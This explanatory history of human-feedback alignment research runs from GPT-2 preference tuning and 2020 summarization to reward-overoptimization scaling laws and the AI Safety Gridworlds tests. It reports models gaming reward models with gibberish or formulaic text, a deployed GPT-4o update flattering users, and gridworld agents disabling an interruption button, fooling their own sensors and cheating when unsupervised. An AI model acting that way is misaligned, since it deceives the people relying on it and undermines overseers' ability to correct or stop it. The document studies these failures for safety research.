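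The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for debate "primarily theoretical". This understates the experimental evidence from the past few years, though few of the experiments resemble an AI agent's work on a long, open-ended task. The survey compares debate with recursive reward modeling and with process reward models, which score each step of a system's reasoning, and concludes that it is too early to rank the three for deployed agents.

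## Fine-tuning GPT-2 on human preferences, 2019

Amplification and debate need AI systems that can discuss a problem with a person, which the Atari agents and simulated robots could not do. Christiano had planned to move to language almost immediately. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later developed OpenAI's first GPT models, helped him build a prototype with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one piece at a time. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language project in the first half of 2018 and to run an early version of amplification on language models by the end of the year. He later said both timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

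Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and, by Christiano's account, was more convinced than Christiano that language was the most important area to study. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models, that is, to train existing models further for a particular purpose. He told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that he, Christiano and Amodei had been working on safety methods as thought experiments and toy mathematical models, and now needed to try them in real language to find out what would go wrong. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave the further reason that people use natural language to talk about abstract ideas and subtle moral ones.

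While the project was under way, Daniel Ziegler, an engineer on the team, described it to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *PhD or programming?*. He called the earlier experiments "toy tasks" and said nobody cared about making agents do backflips. About four people were working on language, which was a lot for a safety team of about six. The team usually assigned one researcher or slightly more to a project. Ziegler had left a PhD program to work on AI safety and had turned down an offer from MIRI because he found OpenAI's approach more promising.

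The team also needed better language models. Amodei has since said that the whole reason for scaling up OpenAI's models was that the existing ones weren't smart enough to train on human feedback. Others at the company had their own reasons for building larger models, but the scaling and feedback work proceeded in parallel. The first feedback project used GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in 2019.

### Four choices and a reward model

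In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. GPT-2 writes by assigning a probability to each of 50,257 possible next tokens (words or parts of words), picking one, and repeating. It was already a policy, so the team only had to change which texts it favored.

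For each input, such as a news article, the model wrote four responses, and a rater picked the best. Reading the article took most of the rater's time, so choosing among four responses gave more information for the time spent than choosing between two. The team had first asked for scores from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model's writing changed. Scale AI supplied the raters, most of them freelancers, and tested them with questions whose answers several trusted raters had agreed on.

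The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that produced a single score. The team trained it on the choices with the 2017 formula, extended from two options to four. Because it started from GPT-2, it did not have to learn language from scratch from a few thousand judgments. The team also tried to use one network as both reward model and policy, but this did not work. The policy trained on two million responses, while the reward model had at most 60,000 judgments, and training on the judgments long enough to balance the two made the network memorize them.

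### The KL penalty

To keep the policy from exploiting the reward model, as the Atari agents had done, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2. The policy trained on

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / ρ(*y* | *x*)].

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the response and *r* is the reward model's score. The original model writes *y* with probability ρ(*y* | *x*), and the policy in training writes it with probability π(*y* | *x*). The logarithm is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as π(*y* | *x*) rises relative to ρ(*y* | *x*). β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is never negative and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

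As an invented example, suppose the policy can continue a story with either two ordinary tokens or a string of gibberish that the reward model overrates. Training has raised the probability of the first token from 20% to 40% and of the second from 5% to 15%, so the pair is six times as likely as before. The original model almost never wrote the gibberish, but the policy now writes it half the time.

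| | Ordinary continuation | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score, *r* | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Probability under the original model, ρ | 0.01 | 0.000000000001 |
| Probability under the policy, π | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| log(π/ρ) | 1.79 | 26.94 |
| Final reward *R* with β = 0.1 | 1.32 | 0.31 |
| Final reward *R* with β = 0.03 | 1.45 | 2.19 |

The ordinary continuation scores higher than the gibberish when β is 0.1, but lower when β is 0.03. The team used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), programs usually apply the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the end. With β at 0.1, the penalties for the two ordinary tokens would be about 0.07 and 0.11.

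The best policy under this objective writes each response with a probability proportional to ρ(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). If β is 0.1 and one response scores 0.1 higher than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 2.7 compared with the original model. A full point of difference multiplies them by about 22,000. So the penalty never rules out a response, and a large enough error in the reward model can outweigh it.

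To test training without the penalty, the team replaced the raters with a program that scored how positive a text was. The policy learned to answer every prompt with a string that began "! These These These sound flowed instantly", which the program scored as 99.97% positive. A bonus for varied output, a common alternative to the penalty, produced different gibberish.

In the style experiments, the team also relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic, because raters judged only whether the text was, for example, cheerful. Two runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. For these tasks, the program therefore adjusted β by at most 2% at a time until the divergence reached a target of 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 nats for descriptive text.

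Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to generate music and dialogue. Florian Böhm and colleagues also learned a reward from people's evaluations of summaries, independently of OpenAI and in the same year. Like the precedents for the 2017 method, this gives some support to the irrelevance version of the charge. OpenAI's version used larger models and covered more tasks, and it became a common reference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits the 2019 paper with formalizing many terms that are still standard, including KL distances.

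By 2026 the penalty was still common but no longer universal. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs for reasoning models that succeeded without it. It also points out that if the reward is wrong, a policy kept close to its starting point still maximizes the wrong thing. Other researchers keep the penalty but change the model it measures distance from. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), periodically replacing the original model in the formula with a more recent copy of the policy worked better than gradually lowering β.

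### Cheerful and descriptive stories

In the first two tasks with human raters, GPT-2 continued passages from novels in a given style. Raters picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. In one passage, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. In the original model's continuation, the constable asks whether he can help. In the continuation from the model trained for cheerfulness, he "stood up and smiled as he saw them, obviously pleased to see them".

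After training on 5,000 human judgments, the model produced continuations that raters preferred to the original model's for 88% of passages in the cheerful task and 86% in the descriptive one. Each task was evaluated on 1,024 passages, with a majority vote of three raters deciding each passage. Training on 20,000 judgments instead made almost no difference.

The more telling comparison was with a policy trained on the program that judged how positive a text was. That program had learned from Amazon product reviews, and an engineer might use a ready-made measure like it instead of asking people. Raters preferred the policy trained on human judgments 77% of the time. Evidently a cheerful scene in a novel differs from a cheerful product review, and the policy learned the difference from 5,000 direct judgments.

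### Summaries that copied

Summarization was a harder test. Irving told Filan that the team chose it because it seemed "closed", meaning a rater could judge a summary from the article alone. The models summarized news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts whose authors had added their own summary after the label "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The team trained the main models on 60,000 four-way choices.

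Ziegler and colleagues compared the models trained only on human feedback with the original GPT-2, a supervised model trained to imitate human summaries, and a model trained both ways. They also included the human summaries and a crude baseline that copied the first three sentences of each text. The table gives the share of texts for which raters preferred the model trained only on human feedback.

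| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised model with added human feedback | 80% | 74% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

In most of these results, the model beat human writers by a wide margin, but the last row is a reason not to take them at face value. Raters liked the first three sentences of the source text even better, preferring them to the human summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news.

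The model had learned to summarize mostly by copying, taking 98% of its sentences straight from the text for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. It copied selectively, starting with the first three words of the text in 78% of news summaries but in only 1.4% when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". The team called such models "smart copiers". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the team could not attribute this skill to the reward model.

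One harmless explanation for the copying is that the original GPT-2 sometimes copied, raters rewarded the accurate summaries that resulted, and training strengthened the tendency. The instructions told raters to mark down inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always true to its source. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model was accurate on 29 news articles and 26 Reddit posts. The supervised model was accurate on only 19 and 8, and its errors often came from swapping names or running separate sentences together.

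Raters preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Accuracy can't explain this preference, because the researchers found the human summaries accurate and better at getting the main point across. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers suggested that raters wanted to work fast and had found a shortcut: "if the summary copies, then select it." Raters could spot a copied sentence in a few seconds, but they had to read the article to check a paraphrase.

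Other evidence for the shortcut is mixed, and the Reddit results are less worrying than the result for news. According to an appendix to the paper, two raters picked the same summary of a Reddit post 46% of the time, a rater and a researcher 38% of the time, and two researchers 61% of the time. Chance would give 25%. This pattern would fit raters sharing a habit that the researchers did not, but the samples were small, and the main text gives the agreement between raters and researchers as 46%, not 38%. Some of the Reddit summaries were also poor. One that the paper reprints reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a rater could easily have rejected it without using a shortcut.

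If the team's explanation is right, the failure was more like the 2017 grasping task than the frozen Atari models. The reward model seems to have predicted the raters' choices well, but those choices were a poor measure of what the researchers wanted. More judgments of the same kind would not have helped, and neither could the KL penalty, since copied sentences are natural text. Human feedback reflects what particular people choose given their instructions, the time they have, and their reasons to hurry.

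The usual test, in which the raters who trained a model also evaluate it, could not have revealed the copying. Ziegler and colleagues called this practice "perilous" because a high score shows only that the model has learned to please the raters. They caught the copying because they could read the summaries and disagree with the raters. If they had been unable to judge the work themselves, their only evidence would have been the preference rates, which looked excellent.

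The researchers proposed asking raters to describe a summary's faults or suggest a correction, since two people who disagree about the worst fault may still agree that each has found a real one. For the 2020 follow-up, OpenAI changed how it chose and supervised raters. Irving also came to doubt the choice of task. He told Filan that summarization isn't a closed task after all, because a good summary may use facts from outside the article to explain jargon or convert a currency. In 2019, OpenAI had instructed raters to treat any such addition as a fault.

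### Collecting judgments before or during training

Ziegler and colleagues also compared offline and online collection of human judgments. In the offline version, raters judged only text from the original GPT-2, and the team finished training the reward model before the policy began to train. In the online version, raters kept judging the policy's latest output, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times during policy training. One reason to prefer the online version was a 2017 experiment in which a Pong agent trained on offline feedback learned to prolong rallies endlessly instead of scoring.

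Online data collection made no difference on the style tasks, apparently because the offline policies stayed close enough to the original model for the early judgments to remain useful. In summarization, raters preferred the online model for 64% of Reddit posts (71% in the paper's introduction) and 65% of news articles, and the offline model often got facts wrong. The team could not afford to repeat runs with human raters, and on Reddit posts the model trained on 60,000 judgments lost to one trained on 30,000 in 60% of comparisons. Since doubling the data can appear to make a model worse, the online model's advantage in single runs may be partly due to chance.

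Online collection was also hard to run because a fault in any part stopped the whole system. The researchers often had to switch to offline runs to find the cause. Scale AI had to return each judgment within about half an hour, which left little time to check quality. By the time it identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The team partly blamed this set-up for their failure to notice the raters' shortcut.

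The researchers recommended working in batches: collect a large set of judgments, train the reward model, train the policy with the reward model fixed, then collect judgments on the new policy and repeat. Anthropic later did something similar, retraining its models about once a week on fresh feedback, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

### A reversed sign

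During the style experiments, a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the text raters liked least. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that this would usually have produced incoherent text. But the same mistake also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy continued to produce natural English. It behaved as if its objective were −*r* − β log(π/ρ), with the reward reversed and the penalty working normally.

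In one training run for the task of writing cheerful text, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce text that raters would score poorly. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, whatever its mood, and the policy quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when the run had finished. They suggested a safeguard modeled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production, so that a rater who noticed such a problem could halt the run.

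The incident became a popular cautionary tale, and a 2024 video script posted by Writer, a forum user, describes a typo that created "an evil AI". The paper covers it in one paragraph, as a bug, and gives no measurements. The incident is interesting because everything else worked well. The raters had given clear judgments, the reward model had learned them, and the penalty kept the text fluent. A reward model that can recognize the worst possible output can also be used to train a policy to produce it, and in this case a minus sign was the only change needed.

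## Learning to summarize from human feedback, 2020

The GPT-2 project had produced summaries that raters liked far more than the researchers did. OpenAI returned to the task under Christiano, who had taken over the team after Irving left for DeepMind. The team kept the basic method but used larger models and changed how it worked with raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported that raters preferred the model's summaries to ones people had written, and measured how the summaries got worse when training went too far.

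### Reddit posts and three training steps

This time the team trained only on Reddit posts. It started with about three million posts whose authors had added a "TL;DR" summary, then removed duplicates, posts longer than 512 tokens, and posts from forums that the general public would struggle to understand. For initial fine-tuning, it kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to reduce the effect of differences in length. This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships.

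The researchers avoided training on news because raters again preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written reference summary. They read 143 of these comparisons to find out why. In 20 of them, raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point, often because editors had written them for people who had already seen the headline, and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters had judged reasonably. This makes laziness a less likely explanation for the 2019 news result, since some of the human-written summaries that lost to copied text were poor.

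The models were in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, and the main ones had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Each first learned to imitate the Reddit authors' own summaries. The team then went through three steps, which it could repeat:

1. Raters compared pairs of summaries of the same post. The summaries came from the current model, earlier models, the original authors and simple baselines.
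2. A reward model learned to predict the choices.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the policy to score highly on the reward model, over a million practice summaries, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitating model.

Stiennon and colleagues trained the reward model with the 2017 formula, applied to whole summaries. The policy received its score only when the summary was finished. Another network, the value function, estimated how well an unfinished summary would turn out. In 2019 the value function had shared its parameters with the policy. They separated the two because early updates to a shared network could damage what the policy already knew, and this separation led to higher rewards.

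Raters made 64,832 comparisons in all. The team collected them in large batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended, and trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The last model's training data included 8,293 comparisons between summaries from two policies trained against the previous reward model, so raters could correct that model's mistakes on the kind of text it had rewarded.

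### Hiring, training and checking the raters

According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, not by the summary. Hourly pay gave them one less reason to hurry. The contractors came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge.

The researchers first made many comparisons themselves and wrote instructions based on their own disagreements. New raters went through paid training, where they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading a post, a rater wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, because a vague summary looks clearer to someone who has already read the post. The rater then read the post and compared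 the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could see which raters disagreed with each other. The team showed raters examples of these disagreements, answered questions in a chat room, held video calls and dismissed the weakest performers. The table lists the resulting rates of agreement. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement, and the first three figures have margins of error of two to four points.

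| Who agreed | On which summaries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A rater and a researcher | Pairs from one supervised model | 77% |
| Two researchers | Pairs from one supervised model | 73% |
| A rater and a researcher | The whole training set (estimate) | 73% |
| Two raters | The whole training set | 72% |
| The majority of three raters and a researcher | Part of the training set | 77% |

In 2019 the researchers had agreed with each other much more than with their raters. By the 2020 paper that gap was gone, which is the best evidence that the team had fixed the earlier problem. Much disagreement remained because many of the choices were close. When researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discarding the less confident answers, or the answers of less reliable raters, generally made the reward model worse.

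The work took raters thousands of hours, or minutes per comparison, whereas raters in 2017 had needed about four seconds to compare two video clips. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days.

### Preference over human-written summaries

Raters compared the models' summaries with those the Reddit posters had written themselves. They preferred the summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback in 61% of comparisons. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, and about 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model.

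Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the feedback models learned to write close to the length limit. To correct for this, the team fitted a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from the two summaries' sources and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate preferences at equal length. This reduced the larger model's preference rate from 70% to about 65%. Length accounted for roughly a third of its advantage over a supervised model of the same size. When raters scored summaries separately, they gave the larger feedback model the top mark 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written summaries and 20% for the supervised model. The feedback model improved most on coverage, or how much of the important information it included. It also copied slightly less than the supervised model, so copying can't explain its success.

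In a write-up also titled *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, pointed out that the Reddit summaries varied in quality, so beating them did not make the model superhuman. OpenAI conceded this too. The comparison with supervised learning is also weak because the feedback models benefited from thousands of hours of careful work, while the supervised models imitated summaries that Reddit users had written hastily. Paying people to write an equally expensive set of good summaries might have narrowed the gap, but the team said it could not afford to try.

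A sharper critique, *on learning to summarize*, pointed out that the people who judged the final models were apparently the same people who had supplied the training preferences, so it was not surprising that they liked the results. Stiennon and colleagues can partly answer this, because researchers agreed with raters 73% of the time on these final evaluations too. But the researchers had trained the raters to share their standards. The raters' preference for the model's summaries is therefore good evidence that the model learned those standards, but weaker evidence that other readers would prefer its summaries.

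The critic also asked why reinforcement learning was needed when raters could mark the words that were wrong. The team had not tried that, but it had tested a simpler use of the reward model, called best-of-*n*. The supervised model writes *n* summaries, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. At the same average reward, people judged these summaries about as good as those from reinforcement learning. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the reward model. Reinforcement learning mainly avoids having to write dozens or hundreds of summaries for each request.

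In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the system with openly available models and again found that larger models wrote better summaries. Their models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. Because GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, this result supports the method's reliability more than the exact preference rates. They also found that summaries in the comparison data ran to as many as 169 tokens, far beyond the limit OpenAI had set for the imitation stage.

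### News articles and ROUGE

The team next tested its Reddit-trained models, without further training, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The models' summaries were much shorter than the usual summaries of such articles, so raters scored each summary from 1 to 7 instead of comparing pairs.

| Source of the news summaries | Average length in characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
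| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B model trained on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

On news articles, the feedback model came close in quality to a model of the same size trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. OpenAI also stated in its announcement that raters scored the feedback model above the human-written references after adjusting for length. That claim depends on estimating how good the model's summaries would be at lengths it seldom wrote. It is safer to conclude that the model learned something about summarizing in general from raters' judgments of Reddit summaries.

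Researchers had usually scored summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. In pairs of summaries from the supervised models, raters preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For pairs from the feedback model, whose summaries were better, ROUGE predicted raters' preferences no better than chance. Choosing the best of many summaries by ROUGE also raised quality less than choosing by the reward model, and quality began to fall sooner as the number of candidates grew.

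The reward model had a milder form of the same problem. The larger version agreed with raters on about 70% of pairs of summaries from the supervised models but only 62% of pairs from the trained policy. Raters also agreed less with each other on the policy's summaries, so some of this drop occurred because those pairs were harder to judge.

### Training too hard against the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far the reward could rise before it stopped being useful. They trained a range of policies against an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying β, the weight of the KL penalty. Lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then to 0.05 let the policy move further from the supervised model, increasing the divergence from 3.8 nats to 9.4 and then 19. They pushed one policy to 250 nats. The two models behind the main results ended at 14 and 18 nats.

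Raters compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. The team then plotted the policy's actual win rate, and the win rate the reward model predicted, against the divergence. The summaries improved with light training, but with more training the actual win rate fell further and further below the predicted one. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. OpenAI reported that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of the human-written ones. Past that level the reward model had few good examples to learn from, which may be why its scores became unreliable.

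One post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to take up gymnastics. The heavily trained policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a crude demand for change. Its summary of a post about a password left saved on a work computer used nearly the same phrases, because the policy had found a formula that the reward model scored highly and was fitting each post into it. The researchers noted that such summaries still gave the rough gist of the post.

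Stiennon and colleagues explained that the reward model had limited capacity and was trained on fairly few comparisons, from a narrow range of summaries. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked out in more detail why the two curves diverge. They described overoptimization as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

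Suppose first that a summary's score is its true quality plus a random error. Picking high scores selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, each extra point of score brings on average

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points of quality, where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the errors have a third of the variance of quality, the result is 0.75. The score then exaggerates every improvement by a third, but quality still goes up.

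This kind of random error can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to policies producing text unlike the text the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. That rule works until the policy writes answers longer than any the raters saw.

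Stiennon and colleagues had found rules of this kind in their own reward models. They asked people to improve summaries with small edits, and the larger model scored the improved version higher about 83% of the time, nearly as often as other people preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 63% to 66% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. The smaller reward model also usually gave higher scores to summaries that ended with "What should I do?", even when the posts came from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. Most of its training posts came from people with relationship problems. The pleas at the end of the overoptimized summaries look like an exaggerated version of this bias, although the team did not test the connection.

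### Later measurements of overoptimization

Measuring the effect precisely takes more human judgments than researchers can usually afford. Gao and colleagues therefore let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of texts, smaller "proxy" models learned from most of the labels, and policies trained against the proxies. The researchers could then check the gold score as often as they liked. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

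*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

In these formulas, α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty, describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gain peaks at a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 texts. Losing the whole gain would require choosing from about 200 billion. With reinforcement learning, a policy can keep moving away from its starting point for as long as training continues, so it is easier to go too far by accident.

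Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 texts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. More surprisingly, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same divergence and exploited the proxy about equally, and the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The researchers warned that the KL result could depend on their settings.

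Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on people's choices, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes overoptimization as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

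Still, an imperfect reward does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every text. It ranks texts perfectly, so choosing by it does no harm. With other errors, quality may decline from the start, or decline first and then improve. The outcome depends on whether the errors favor the behavior that training selects for.

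One way to reduce the damage is to train several reward models and combine their scores, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends when a larger reward model is not an option. Another is to keep collecting judgments during training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, improves the result by an amount proportional to log *k*, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. In simulations by Wolf and colleagues, most methods gained little after the third round, and training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Policies that continued from an overoptimized predecessor often failed to recover. Restarting from the supervised model each round was safer but limited how far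 training could go.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They modeled training as choosing the best of many random draws from a bell curve with the help of pairwise comparisons. The best of *m* draws improves only with the square root of log *m*, and ranking *m* draws by comparing every pair takes about *m*²/2 comparisons. The achievable gain is therefore roughly proportional to

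√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the designers allow. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the formula fitted very well. It implies that going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would raise the ceiling by only about 40%. It also gives designers a rule for *K*, which should grow in step with log *M*. If they allow less, they waste some of the data, and if they allow more, they risk overoptimization. The 2020 reward models had already hinted at such slow returns, since doubling the comparisons raised their accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

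Gao, Wolf, Aouad and their colleagues all used a gold model in place of people. Its labels are correct by definition, so their experiments leave out the errors that arise when people approve of things that are bad for them, as they sometimes do. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main one. A reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would not have prevented this behavior. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that such behavior could raise safety concerns, including for mental health. The company began withdrawing the update after three days.

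### Motive, wider effects and more capable systems

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their methods were "motivated in part by longer-term concerns" about AI systems whose aims differ from what people want. They expected mistakes to become subtler and more dangerous as systems became more powerful, whereas a summarizer that makes things up does little harm, and anyone can catch it by reading the original. They also had everyday concerns, such as recommendation systems that promote clickbait because they optimize a crude measure of what users want. Their stated long-term concerns mean the paper meets the definition of safety-motivated work.

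The researchers warned that someone could use the same techniques to make a model more persuasive and manipulate people's beliefs, and that better models could put many people out of work. The method also does not determine whose preferences a model should follow. The researchers could reasonably decide what makes a good summary, but they thought that on more contested questions, members of the affected groups should help define good behavior and work as raters. Their own raters were a narrow group, with Americans making up 45% and Filipinos 30% of the 21 who answered a survey.

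The overoptimization experiment is the part of the work most relevant to advanced AI. Theorists had predicted that a strong optimizer would exploit an imperfect measure of human wishes. DeepMind had seen this happen in Atari games, and the experiment showed it happening in ordinary language, with people as the judges. The failure was gradual and measurable, so developers could stop training before it became serious.

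Stopping in time requires the second curve, however, and the team could draw it only because raters could read a Reddit post and tell whether a summary was good. Quality control likewise worked because the researchers knew what they wanted and could correct raters who misunderstood. On a task that neither researchers nor raters understand, high agreement might just mean that everyone is making the same mistake.

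Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimize more than a smaller one, which is encouraging, but they compared only two sizes. They also cautioned that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might not hold for systems that could.

Stiennon and colleagues did not claim to have solved this problem. They wanted to move on to tasks that people can't easily evaluate, and suggested training AI systems to help evaluate them. OpenAI later produced summaries of entire books, and a reader commenting on the newsletter's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* called them extremely accurate but "not what the book is about". The summary of *Frankenstein* recounted the plot but left out the moral about a scientist meddling with powers he can't control. Checking each sentence against the novel would not have revealed the omission.

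## Test environments for side effects, tampering and safe exploration

OpenAI could measure overoptimization in summaries because it could check the reward model's scores against a second measure of quality, people's ratings. Other researchers at the two laboratories got a second measure by building small artificial worlds, in which the designer decides what counts as safe behavior and can record every violation, including ones that a person watching the agent might miss.

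### A visible reward and a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, November 2017) presented nine test environments. Each is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent learns from a visible reward, while a hidden performance score measures how well it does what the designers wanted. In four of the eight safety problems covered, the reward and the score differ, as they would if an engineer had left something out of the reward. In the other four they are identical, and the difficulty comes from something else, such as a lava lake whose edges shift after training.

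In one world, a box blocks the way to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and each step subtracts one. The agent can push the box to the right, where it can be pushed back, or take a shorter route that pushes it into a corner, where it stays stuck. If the shorter route saves two steps, it earns two more points of visible reward, but the hidden score also subtracts 10 for a box in a corner, so the shorter route scores eight points lower overall.

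In another environment, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the reward is the number of plants that look watered. If the agent stands on the cell with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and it sees every plant as watered, even as the plants dry out. The hidden score counts the plants that really have water. The bucket is a delusion box, and this environment allowed learning algorithms to be tested on one.

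The team trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to collect visible reward well but did badly on the hidden score wherever the reward and the score differed in these ways. They pushed the box into the corner, stood in the bucket, and took a forbidden shortcut whenever a supervisor was absent. In a grid version of CoastRunners, they stepped back and forth on one arrow instead of going around the track.

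The two algorithms behaved differently in the off-switch world, where the agent passes through a corridor in which an interruption stops it half the time, and a button elsewhere disables the interruptions. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow was indifferent to it, as a 2016 theoretical paper had predicted for algorithms that estimate the best action separately from the actions they happen to take. The prediction held only after a small code change made Rainbow learn from what actually happened during an interruption rather than from the move it had proposed. The same property hurt Rainbow's performance in a world where drinking a flask of whisky earns five points but makes most later moves random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the rest of the route as if it would still control all its moves.

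Leike and colleagues expected most of these failures, since neither algorithm could learn about the hidden score. They granted that this can seem unfair to the agent, but argued that real instructions will also be incomplete, and that an agent could still do well by generally favoring reversible actions or by asking people for feedback. Tuning an algorithm to these particular hidden scores would not count as progress. The results mostly confirmed what the designers already believed, so they are best read as a baseline for later methods.

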